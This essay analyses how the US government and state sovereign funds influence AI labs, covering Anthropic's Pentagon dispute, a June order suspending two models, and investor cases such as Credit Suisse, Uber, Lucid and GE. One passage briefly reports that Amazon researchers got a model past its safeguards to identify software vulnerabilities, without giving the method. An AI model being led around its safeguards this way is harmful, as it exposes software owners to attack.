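The Pentagon could end its contract with Anthropic, but one official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). A day before the Pentagon's deadline in late February, Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede", according to O'Brien and Toropin's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's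 products within six months. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would label the company a "supply-chain risk", and OpenAI made a deal to replace Anthropic.

Investors began pressing for a settlement within days. According to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), Amodei discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives. Some investors also approached people they knew in the Trump administration. Investors told Anthropic that they supported it but wanted a solution, and some were annoyed that Amodei had antagonised officials. One person called the situation "an ego and diplomacy problem".

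Anthropic's investors were divided over what the company should do. Mathews (2026) spoke to six of them for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money. Anthropic had more than 270 investors by then, and a lab in that position can usually find some who agree with it.

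Amazon CEO Andy Jassy, whose company is Anthropic's most powerful investor, declined to take Anthropic's side when its dispute with the Pentagon came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). Other investors kept quiet in public. One feared making things worse, and another said Anthropic had asked for silence.

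None of the investors named in these three reports is a state fund, although GIC and MGX had helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round weeks earlier. The two funds may have stayed out of the dispute or spoken to Anthropic privately. Foreign funds had a particular reason to be careful, because lobbying an American company about the US military's use of AI could have drawn the attention of the committee that reviews foreign investment.

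Anthropic changed its tone but kept both limits. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei apologised for an angry internal message, stressed how much Anthropic had in common with the department, and offered to keep supplying Claude at a nominal price while the military found a replacement. Anthropic also announced that it would sue. The investors who wanted better diplomacy got some of it, but Anthropic had its own reasons to sound reasonable, since it was about to go to court and was worried about its customers.

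Anthropic was in a strong enough position to ignore the rest of its investors' advice. It had money from its February funding round, and its annualized revenue had risen from $14 billion to about $19 billion in a few weeks. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei couldn't give in without alienating employees and customers who admired the company's stance, so they recognized that those groups had more influence over him than they did.

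Three months later, GIC and MGX both bought more shares in Anthropic's next round, at a much higher valuation. Anthropic had defied the US government and disappointed some of its investors, but this did no visible harm to its fundraising. That is roughly what we would expect if the passive-holder claim were true. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had been short of cash, or if a state fund were known to have asked for the compromise.

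### What the blacklisting did

The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hegseth said that military contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with the company. Amodei replied that the law named in the notice he had received covered only the use of Claude in military contracts, so contractors could still use it in their other business.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the ban put hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk from defence work alone. The loss could reach "multiple billions of dollars" if customers interpreted the ban as broadly as possible, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Most of the expected damage therefore came from uncertainty about how other companies would react. A well-known investor's refusal can similarly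 cost a start-up much more than the investment itself, because of how others react.

In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports that Lin observed that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

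A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider in October. Morse expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

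Anthropic says that the US government's blacklisting cost it billions of dollars. Even so, its annualized revenue more than tripled between March and the third quarter, and in September it was still defending both of the limits the government had asked it to drop.

OpenAI faced the same demand and accepted the "any lawful use" wording that Anthropic had rejected, saying that existing law already ruled out domestic surveillance. After critics questioned how much protection this gave, OpenAI renegotiated some terms to restrict intelligence agencies' use of its models. MGX owned shares in both labs, so its investment cannot explain why one refused and the other signed. More likely explanations are the views of the labs' leaders and staff, and OpenAI's chance to take a competitor's place.

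### Two models offline in June

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

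On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export-control law barring every foreign national from using the two models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality when they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

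Anthropic obeyed a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5, though it thought the order was wrong. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and said that other public models could find them too. Dozens of security executives supported that view in a letter, according to Roytburg's *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026).

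Amodei had resisted government requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government then ordered Anthropic to withdraw it, and the lab did so within hours.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable the next day, after 19 days without it. By then Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some future models, staff to work beside its testers, and a significant amount of compute for testing and research.

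Pressure doesn't explain all of these changes. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and had long said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process. It would probably have fixed the bypass anyway. But while its newest models were offline, it made what looks like a real concession on model behaviour by accepting extra false alarms to stop a technique it considered largely harmless.

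Anthropic's planned stock-market listing gave it another reason to cooperate. Roytburg points out that investors now had to consider whether the government might switch off the company's main product overnight. In this case, the need for future investment made a lab more deferential to a government that could frighten investors, even though the government was not investing in the lab itself.

The order may have affected OpenAI too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and the wider release came later. OpenAI may have shared the government's concerns, but it had also just seen a competitor lose its best models for refusing a request, which would make any company more inclined to agree.

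Amazon's role is harder to interpret. It had no votes at Anthropic, but its report triggered the order. Amazon may have been alarmed by what its researchers found, but it also sells models that compete with Claude. Accounts differ on whether it went to Anthropic before going to the White House, and there is no evidence that it asked for the models to be taken offline. Still, an investor that wanted to influence a lab could conclude from the episode that approaching the lab's regulator may work better than approaching the lab directly.

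### Shares for Washington

A few weeks after the June order, OpenAI was discussing whether to give the US government 5% of the company, a stake worth $42.6 billion at the March valuation. The Financial Times first reported the talks, and a person familiar with them confirmed to Axios that they were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Altman wanted every leading American lab to put the same share into a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth.

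OpenAI would have donated the shares, so the government would not have been funding the lab. The government might have received about five times as many shares as MGX could have bought in the March round. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the idea seemed like a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

The timing supports that suspicion, because OpenAI was waiting for the White House to approve a wide release of its most powerful models. That delay may explain why OpenAI pushed the idea of a public wealth fund in July. But OpenAI had already proposed one in April (Fortune, 2026), before the government restricted anyone's models, so the delay doesn't explain where the idea came from. OpenAI also had a reason to share its profits with a public worried about losing jobs.

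A gift of shares could also have given OpenAI some influence over the government. Axios noted that an administration that owned 5% of OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether its models reached the market. The plan would probably have needed an act of Congress. A rival bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would have forced large AI companies to hand over 50%. It had no co-sponsors when the advisory firm Aroko wrote about it in July.

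### How withheld investment compares

The American government's tools work at a very different speed from an investor's. The last row of the table describes a threat that a state fund could make, though no fund is known to have carried it out against a lab.

| Tool | When the lab feels it | Can a court reverse it? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order | The same day | Yes, but slowly | Anthropic complied, then changed its safeguards |
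| Blacklisting | Over weeks and months, as customers leave | Yes, and one did in part | Anthropic kept its limits |
| Conditional tranche | At the deadline, nine months away in OpenAI's case | Only if someone breaks the contract | OpenAI restructured, as it already wanted to |
| Refusal to invest again | When the lab next needs money | No | No known case |

The money from March would have given OpenAI time to find another investor if the UAE group had withdrawn in the autumn. Anthropic had no such time in June, and more cash would not have helped, because the government had removed its product rather than its funding.

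One advantage of withholding investment is that a fund doesn't have to explain why it won't buy more shares. It can refuse in private and blame the price, leaving the lab unsure whether politics played a part. By contrast, American law limits how a government may punish a critic, so Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court and partly win.

### From these cases to foreign funds

A foreign government has no power to order an American lab to withdraw a model worldwide. The UAE could block Claude or ChatGPT within its own borders, but most of the labs' customers are elsewhere. The labs' home government therefore has the fastest and strongest tool in these episodes. That tool would mostly limit a foreign fund's influence, because a lab that fears Washington is unlikely to grant Abu Dhabi something Washington opposes. Where the two governments want the same thing, a lab's agreement is weak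 evidence of which one persuaded it.

The private funders are a closer match, but their demands were mostly commercial: ordinary shares, the return of a popular chief executive and an end to a costly quarrel. Labs often wanted these things too. A request to change what a chatbot says about a monarchy would have no such shared benefit, so OpenAI's quick restructuring gives little reason to think a lab would agree to it.

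Anthropic's resistance to the Pentagon may not predict how a lab would respond to a state shareholder. That dispute was public and concerned weapons and surveillance, which mattered a great deal to employees and customers. A small, private request from a shareholder would not draw the same support for refusing, and a few people could grant it without the rest of the company knowing. Refusals are also more likely to be reported than quiet agreements, so the public record probably makes labs look firmer than they are.

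Aroko argued in July that controlling access to models matters more than owning shares in the companies that make them. The June order supports this. But Aroko's newsletter also said its forecast would be undermined if a frontier lab could not close a funding round without state money, among other events. OpenAI's round that autumn came fairly close to meeting that condition. Neither Microsoft in 2023 nor Anthropic's investors in 2026 is a good guide to what a lab would do if a government made a request during such a round.

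## How state investors have behaved in other companies

State funds have bought shares in foreign companies for decades, and economists have studied thousands of these purchases. The companies were more often banks and manufacturers than technology firms, but several of the funds now own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Share prices after a state fund invests

Many of the studies analyse share prices with a method called an event study. Economists first estimate how closely a company's shares normally follow the stock market. They use this to predict the shares' return around the day of an announcement, given how the market moved. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted return. If the shares rise 3% when the predicted rise was 1%, the abnormal return is 2%.

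*Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments* (Dewenter, Han and Malatesta, 2010) found that share prices tend to rise when a state fund buys and fall when it sells. A survey of the field, *A Financial Force to be Reckoned With?* (Fotak, Gao and Megginson, 2016), reports the study's average abnormal returns over three days as 1.52% for 227 purchases and -1.37% for 47 sales. The gains grew with the size of the stake up to a point and then shrank. Dewenter and colleagues' explanation is that a large shareholder can monitor the managers and lobby for the company, but a very large one can also take the company's assets for itself.

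Slightly more than half of the companies later experienced at least one event that suggested the fund was monitoring or influencing them. This counts against the idea that state funds just hold their shares and wait. But companies without state shareholders also replace managers and win contracts, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often such events happened at similar companies that had no state investor.

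Kotter and Lel (2011), in *Friends or Foes?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that state funds resemble passive institutional investors. The 417 investments they studied produced a similar rise in share prices, about 2.25%, but the study found no substantial long-run effect on the companies' performance or governance. Both studies could be right, because a fund might influence half the companies it invests in without changing their average profits.

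*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compared 1,018 purchases by state funds with 5,975 by private financial investors from the same countries. The average abnormal return was 0.84% for the state funds and 4.82% for the private investors. Much of this gap arose because state funds chose different kinds of companies, mainly larger ones. After allowing for this, a gap of about 1.3 percentage points remained, worth more than $60 million per investment. Over the next three years, the companies that state funds had bought into also did worse on profitability and sales growth.

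Bortolotti and colleagues considered two explanations for the discount. Governments might use their funds to make companies do things that cost the other owners money, in which case the discount should be larger when the fund has a big stake or a director on the board. Or the funds might leave bad managers alone for fear of a political row, in which case the discount should be larger when the fund has little say. The results supported the first explanation, political interference. The discount was larger when a fund took a board seat, and when a fund under tight government control bought a bigger stake.

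One example is Grupo Torras, a Spanish conglomerate that collapsed under the majority ownership of the Kuwait Investment Office. The office faced accusations of taking $300 million from the group for political payments during the first Gulf War, mostly to influence public opinion. A fund that owns 2% of an AI lab could not take money from the lab in this way.

The discount is therefore evidence that state investors sometimes interfere when they have formal power. It is much weaker evidence about a fund whose only power is to decline to invest in the next funding round.

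### Board seats

State funds appointed directors in 9% of the investments that Bortolotti and colleagues studied, compared with 25% of similar investments by private investors. In their own countries, the funds appointed directors slightly more often than private investors did (30% against 23%), but abroad they did so much less often (under 7% against 29%). State funds are evidently willing to appoint directors but hold back where a foreign government might object.

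The table covers three funds that have invested in labs. It also includes Mubadala, which co-founded MGX, and Norway's oil fund for comparison. The figures come from Bortolotti and colleagues and cover investments in listed companies up to 2012.

| Fund | Investments | Average stake bought | Took a board seat | Rated as politically directed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | 16 | 33.8% | 0% | Yes |
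| QIA | 66 | 11.0% | 9.9% | Yes |
| Temasek | 196 | 19.1% | 5.9% | No |
| GIC | 102 | 7.0% | 3.7% | No |
| Norway's oil fund | 402 | 0.3% | 0% | No |

In a small sample of sixteen investments, Mubadala bought a third of each company on average and never appointed a director. Managers would presumably still listen to an owner with a stake that large, so counting board seats understates the influence a state fund can have.

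The last column depends on a judgement about what makes a fund political. Bortolotti and colleagues used a 2008 scorecard that correctly credited GIC with letting its managers make the investment decisions themselves. Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, in *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, looked instead at whether politicians took part in running the fund. They correctly gave GIC as an example, because Singapore's former prime minister Lee Kuan Yew chaired its board and the serving prime minister was his deputy.

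### Where politics affects the funds

Bernstein and colleagues studied 2,662 deals by 29 state funds between 1984 and 2007. Many of the companies were private, as the AI labs were when state funds first invested in them, but the median stake was 50%, far larger than the funds' stakes in the labs. Funds with politicians in their management were more likely to invest at home. They also tended to buy into industries whose shares were expensive relative to profits, especially at home, and those valuations tended to fall afterwards. Funds that relied on outside managers showed the opposite pattern.

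The politicians seem to have used their influence mainly to support local business, and the same funds did not particularly favor expensive industries in their foreign deals. Bernstein and colleagues warn that their measures are "extremely crude" and show only correlations. But if the findings hold for the Gulf funds, a lab should expect more requests to bring jobs and investment to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh than requests about what its chatbot says.

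*Bilateral political relations and sovereign wealth fund investment* (Knill, Lee and Mauck, 2012) found that political relations between countries helped explain where state funds invested, but had less to do with how much they invested. Surprisingly, the funds preferred countries with which their own had weaker relations. Governments may have been using investment to improve those relations, or the funds may have been spreading their risks. Knill and colleagues think the funds' motives were partly non-financial. However, a study by Avendaño and Santiso, described by Fotak and colleagues, compared almost 14,000 shareholdings of state funds with 11,600 of large mutual funds and found no great difference in how the two groups chose investments.

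A few other studies looked more directly at what companies did after a state fund invested in them. In *Sovereign wealth fund investments and the US political process*, Calluzzo, Dong and Godsell (2017) found that American companies gave more to political campaigns after such an investment. The funds also favored companies that already gave. In a press release on Newswise, Calluzzo called this "some of the first evidence consistent with political motives" for state funds' investments in the United States.

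The rise in political contributions could reflect a fund's wishes, but companies could also be protecting themselves. A company that has just gained a foreign government as a shareholder has good reason to seek support in Congress, whether or not the fund asks for anything. For a lab, this would be a form of anticipatory deference, though to the US government rather than to the fund.

State investment can also bring a company government contracts. *The Impact of Foreign Government Investments* (Sojli and Tham, 2011) studied 66 large investments in American companies in which the fund planned to take an active role. Fotak and colleagues report that the companies became more valuable afterwards, and that Sojli and Tham traced the increase to government contracts. A company that receives such contracts has a reason to please the state even if it never needs another investment from it. An event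 study would show the gain to shareholders but no sign of political influence.

Liang and Renneboog studied companies' environmental, social and governance scores, including how they changed after outside shocks such as a scandal. Scores did not change significantly more where a state fund owned shares than elsewhere, which suggests that the funds weren't steering companies on these matters. The scores cover matters closer to the non-commercial conduct at issue in AI labs, but they are too broad to show whether a company had stopped speaking about one country.

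### Why the averages miss small favours

Returns measure interference well only when it costs the company a lot of money, as it did at Grupo Torras. A favour that costs little, such as dropping a line from a lab's usage rules, would not show up in the share price. Event studies also end within days of the purchase, so they measure what investors expect the fund to do rather than what it does.

Selection bias makes all of these studies harder to interpret, because the companies in the two groups may have differed before anybody invested. In the 2015 study, state funds made 49% of their purchases during a banking or financial crisis, compared with 4% for private funds. If the companies they bought into during a crisis later did badly, the crisis might have been the cause rather than the fund.

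Whether state funds seem to choose stronger or weaker companies depends on the comparison. Kotter and Lel found that state funds prefer large companies that are performing poorly. In Bortolotti and colleagues' data, the companies state funds chose were more profitable than those private investors chose, many of which were tiny and losing money. Fotak and colleagues also summarise a study by Fernandes of 8,000 shareholdings, which found that companies with state-fund shareholders were worth over 15% more, relative to their assets, than others. The funds could have produced this result by buying companies that were already highly valued, without adding any value themselves.

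Economists try to correct for differences between state-backed and privately backed companies by giving more weight to private deals that resemble the state funds' deals, or by comparing only closely matched pairs. These methods can account for size, industry and profitability, but not for attitudes that nobody recorded. A lab whose leaders already want a data centre in Abu Dhabi is more likely to seek money there, so state ownership and Gulf data centres could be correlated even if the money didn't influence where labs built.

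Governments also affect which deals researchers can study. Lattanzio and Megginson argue in *International Relations and Sovereign Wealth Funds' Political Value* that if states use their funds politically, relations between countries should affect both what the funds buy and how closely foreign regulators examine them. If regulators block the most political deals, or funds never propose them, the remaining deals will understate the funds' political aims.

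The biggest difference from the labs is that most of the companies in the 2015 study received no money from the state fund. Only 135 of the 1,018 state purchases, or 13%, put new money into the company. In the rest, the fund bought its shares from another investor. An average across all the companies is therefore a poor test of whether needing more state money gives a government leverage over a company.

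### Bigger deals in younger companies

State funds have moved closer to the AI labs' sector since those studies. Around 2015 they changed how they invested in unlisted technology companies, according to the United Nations agency for intellectual property (WIPO, 2020). Before then, they were already buying stakes directly as well as investing through venture capital funds.

Deals have also become much larger. A report by Spain's IE University (2026, available from Invest in Spain) counted 391 direct investments by state funds between July 2024 and December 2025, almost 17% fewer than in the previous report. But total spending rose 91% to $404 billion, about a third of it on AI-related investments, according to DealStreetAsia's *Geopolitical shifts drive sovereign funds towards national priorities, study finds*. That is just over $1 billion per deal, more than twice the average in the previous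 report. In the 2015 study, half of the state purchases were worth less than $19 million.

The report's editor, Javier Capapé, told DealStreetAsia that governments increasingly use the funds to carry out national strategies. If so, the older averages probably understate how political the funds are now. Large private deals are also more likely to bring in new money and to leave the company wanting more. But a count of deals doesn't show what the funds asked for, and individual companies are a better source for that.

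### Credit Suisse

Lenders sometimes expect a state shareholder to rescue a company in trouble. Fotak and colleagues summarise a study by Bertoni and Lugo of 391 state-fund investments. The cost of insuring the companies' debt against default fell after the investments, even when the fund had bought its shares from other investors and the company had received nothing. However, Borisova and colleagues found, using bond data, that companies with state-fund shareholders paid more to borrow. Where lenders do count on a rescue, a state shareholder can do the company a lot of damage by ruling one out.

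Saudi National Bank, Credit Suisse's largest shareholder, ruled out more assistance to the Swiss bank in March 2023. It had bought 9.9% of Credit Suisse for about $1.5 billion in late 2022, when Credit Suisse was raising capital. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owned 37% of Saudi National Bank, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Top Shareholder Rules Out More Assistance to Bank*.

On 15 March a Bloomberg interviewer asked the Saudi bank's chairman, Ammar Al Khudairy, whether the bank would provide more money if Credit Suisse needed it. He replied "absolutely not". *Credit Suisse's biggest backer says can't put up more cash* (Reuters, 2023) reports that his main reason was the extra regulation the bank would face if its stake rose above 10%. Credit Suisse's shares fell by more than 30% at one point and closed 24% down, according to Fortune (2023).

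That day the Swiss authorities announced that Credit Suisse met its capital requirements and that the central bank would lend to it if necessary. Customers still withdrew their money faster, and within days the government arranged for a rival, UBS, to take over the bank. The Swiss central bank later wrote that Al Khudairy's remark "was probably the ultimate trigger" of the loss of confidence, as quoted in the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*.

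Credit Suisse was in serious trouble before he spoke. Customers had withdrawn more than $110 billion in the last quarter of 2022, according to L'Orient Today, and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank had frightened investors earlier that week. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA (2023), blamed a badly executed strategy, repeated scandals and management errors. A parliamentary inquiry also blamed years of mismanagement, Daily Sabah reported.

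The refusal also hurt the Saudis. Saudi National Bank lost about $1.2 billion, or 80% of what it had paid for its stake, according to *Saudi National Bank is losing $1.2 billion on its Credit Suisse stake* (Gordon, 2023). Al Khudairy left his job less than two weeks after the refusal. QIA, which had increased its own Credit Suisse stake in January, also lost money, according to Swissinfo.

None of this was a political demand. A threat has to give the other side a way to avoid it, and Al Khudairy named nothing Credit Suisse could do to change his answer. He was responding to a journalist, and he lost his job over the consequences.

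The episode shows that a harmless explanation may not protect a company. The 10% rule was unrelated to Credit Suisse's health, so in principle other investors should have ignored it. Lenders in Darmouni's study similarly seemed not to hold it against borrowers when their old bank had problems of its own. But Al Khudairy told Bloomberg that there were "many reasons" beyond regulation, which left people to guess what they were.

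Credit Suisse depended on its customers' confidence in a way that no AI lab does. A bank lends out money that depositors can demand back at once, so a rumour can make it fail within a week. A lab's customers don't lose their savings if it fails, and its private shareholders cannot easily sell. If Abu Dhabi's funds had publicly ended their support for OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, the damage would probably have taken months, as the company's valuation fell and its suppliers became more cautious.

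### Uber and the Khashoggi murder

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) invested $3.5 billion in Uber in June 2016, at a valuation of $62.5 billion, and the fund's head, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, joined Uber's board. Uber was losing heavily and relied on investors to keep growing, much as OpenAI does now. SoftBank became Uber's largest shareholder in 2018, and PIF had committed $45 billion to SoftBank's Vision Fund.

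In October 2018 Saudi agents murdered Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist who wrote for The Washington Post, in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said he was troubled by the reports and pulled out of PIF's investment conference in Riyadh. Uber kept PIF's money, and Al-Rumayyan stayed on Uber's board.

A year later, Khosrowshahi told Axios that the murder was a serious mistake and compared it to Uber's own mistakes with self-driving cars, one of which had killed a pedestrian. He contacted Axios soon afterwards to express regret, and after the interview was broadcast he said publicly that he had been wrong to call the murder a mistake.

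The timing is the reverse of what the dependence claim predicts. Khosrowshahi stayed away from Riyadh when Uber was still private and might have wanted more Saudi money. He later called the murder a mistake, which may seem to excuse a government that owns some of Uber's shares. But by then Uber had raised about $8 billion on the stock market and didn't need more money from PIF.

One bad answer in an interview is weak evidence, and many other executives also skipped the conference. Still, the simplest explanation for the answer is that Khosrowshahi worked with Al-Rumayyan on the board, and people find it awkward to condemn a colleague's boss. A lab's chief executive who met a fund's representatives often enough could feel the same awkwardness even if the fund had no board seat, and a stock-market listing would not remove it. Public anger did limit its effect at Uber, where customers were soon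 calling for a boycott, but it can do so only when the remark is public.

### Endeavor gives the money back

Endeavor, a Hollywood talent agency that also owned the mixed martial arts league UFC, sold a small stake to PIF, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, for $400 million in 2018. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, Endeavor returned the money.

Endeavor could afford to return the Saudi investment, which was worth roughly six weeks of its 2018 revenue of about $3.6 billion, and it had other wealthy backers. It abandoned a stock-market listing in September 2019 because demand was weak, but investors had turned against several loss-making companies that autumn, and Endeavor listed successfully in 2021. The Saudis didn't shut it out permanently either, since UFC, still under Endeavor's control, held its first event in Riyadh in June 2024.

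A company can return state money and still do business with the state a few years later, as Endeavor did with Saudi Arabia. This supports the passive-holder claim, but only for a company that, like Endeavor, had little need of the money. Endeavor also acted when Saudi Arabia was under intense international scrutiny, and it might have lost clients in Hollywood if it had kept the investment.

A lab would find it harder to return a state's investment, as Endeavor did, once the lab's shares had risen. MGX probably paid about $7 billion for Anthropic shares that were worth about $27 billion after the listing. MGX would be unlikely to accept its $7 billion back, and Anthropic's other shareholders would object to paying $27 billion to buy it out on principle. The practical time for a fast-growing lab to refuse a state investor is therefore before it invests.

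### Lucid's Saudi factory

Lucid, a Californian maker of electric cars, is the clearest case of a state investor getting a factory built. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) agreed in 2018 to invest more than $1 billion, which paid for Lucid's first factory, in Arizona. By the time Lucid listed its shares in 2021, the fund owned about 60% of it. In 2022 Lucid agreed to build a second factory, near Jeddah. That factory opened in September 2023 and at first assembled up to 5,000 cars a year from kits made in Arizona.

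The Saudi plant made more sense for Saudi Arabia than for Lucid, which delivered only about 6,000 cars in 2023 and could already make several times as many at its Arizona factory. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) is trying to create national champions in industries including car-making, according to the CFA Institute, which reports that domestic projects took around 70% of the fund's investment in the four years to 2025.

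Saudi Arabia also paid well for what it got from Lucid. It offered the company up to $3.4 billion in financing and incentives over 15 years and agreed to buy as many as 100,000 of its cars over ten years. PIF invested another $1.8 billion in 2023 and at least $2.5 billion in 2024.

Lucid depended on PIF for its survival, and PIF's stake of about 60% let it outvote all other shareholders. Either would have been enough for PIF to get a factory, so we can't use this case to learn what dependence does without control. No state fund owns close to that share of a frontier lab. A lab is also usually short of compute, so it may want a Gulf data centre even without pressure from an investor, whereas Lucid already had more factory capacity than it needed.

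### General Electric and Mubadala

Mubadala's much smaller stake in the American conglomerate General Electric (GE) is a closer comparison to the labs. In 2009 Mubadala announced that it owned about 0.6% of GE and intended to become one of its ten largest shareholders. The next year the two companies set up a finance business, Mubadala GE Capital, and committed equal amounts to it. Reports at the time described the venture as central to Abu Dhabi's plans to develop its financial sector and train its citizens to work in it.

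Bortolotti and colleagues think that GE gave Abu Dhabi this venture in return for Mubadala's investment in GE, at the expense of GE's other shareholders. They cite the ratings agency Moody's, which later judged the business weak and only modestly profitable. If Bortolotti and colleagues are right, a fund that owned less than 1% of a company and had no director on its board got that company to help build an industry in the fund's home country.

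The evidence given for calling GE's venture with Mubadala a favour is mostly the order of events. The venture's disappointing results don't show that it was one, and GE's finance arm had its own reasons to want a wealthy partner just after a financial crisis. GE could also raise money elsewhere, and had raised $15 billion from Warren Buffett and the stock market in October 2008. If Mubadala bought its shares on the stock market, GE did not receive the money.

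GE gained a partner willing to put up half the capital for a new business, with the prospect of more. An Abu Dhabi fund could offer a lab a similar deal by buying some of its shares and paying for much of a local data centre. The lab might accept because it would get the data centre cheaply, and the fund's 1% or 2% of the votes would play no part in that decision.

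## Whether data centres followed the money

OpenAI's arrangement with Abu Dhabi looks a lot like GE's. MGX bought shares in OpenAI, and within a year another Abu Dhabi company had agreed to build OpenAI a huge data centre. xAI and Mistral also have plans with state-backed partners, while Anthropic has taken Gulf money but has no known site of its own in the region.

Companies describe the size of a data centre by the electricity its computers can use. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

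### Stargate in Abu Dhabi

MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, as Arabian Business reported. In January 2025 it became a founding investor in Stargate, the venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are building data centres in the United States. MGX joined OpenAI's next funding round in March. In May, President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the first gigawatt of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. A week later, OpenAI announced that it would be a partner in that first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE.

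The money came before the data centre, as the dependence claim predicts. But the campus came out of an agreement between two governments, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) shows. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres. In return it got access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report.

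The US government also controlled the project's timing. Construction began in 2025, but the Commerce Department did not authorise chip exports to G42, the project's leader, until November. It allowed G42 up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. The first Nvidia chips for the campus reached the UAE in May 2026, a year after the announcement (Hancock, 2026, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*). MGX kept investing in OpenAI throughout that year, with no visible effect on when the chips arrived.

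Stargate UAE's first 200 MW was due to start running in 2026. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described it only as "expected". In mid-November, a press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) described it as "supposed to be live this year". OpenAI already runs some services on chips in the UAE, but it's unclear how many chips there are or whether any are at the new campus.

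Iran's attacks have changed Stargate UAE more than any investor is known to have. In March 2026 they damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of the site. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

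Reuters' sources said the UAE will now probably spread most of the 5 GW across the country instead of building it all on one campus. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive computers inside mountains. The sources expected the first phase to go ahead at its current site, with extra protection from attack. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

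### Four agreements in November

Dina reported that OpenAI was negotiating with the UAE for both money and compute on 22 October, when it told investors it wanted signatures for its autumn round by the end of the following week. On 31 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026) predicted that UAE investors would anchor the round.

Two days later, Sam Altman spoke at the opening of ADIPEC, an energy conference in Abu Dhabi, and the emirate announced four agreements with OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Must Retain Control as OpenAI Expands UAE AI Deals* (2026). The same week, TMTPost carried the report that a UAE group would be the largest investor in OpenAI's round.

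The energy agreement is with ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the multi-year deal also includes G42, and that ADNOC says it will be the first energy company to use Frontier, OpenAI's system for running AI agents.

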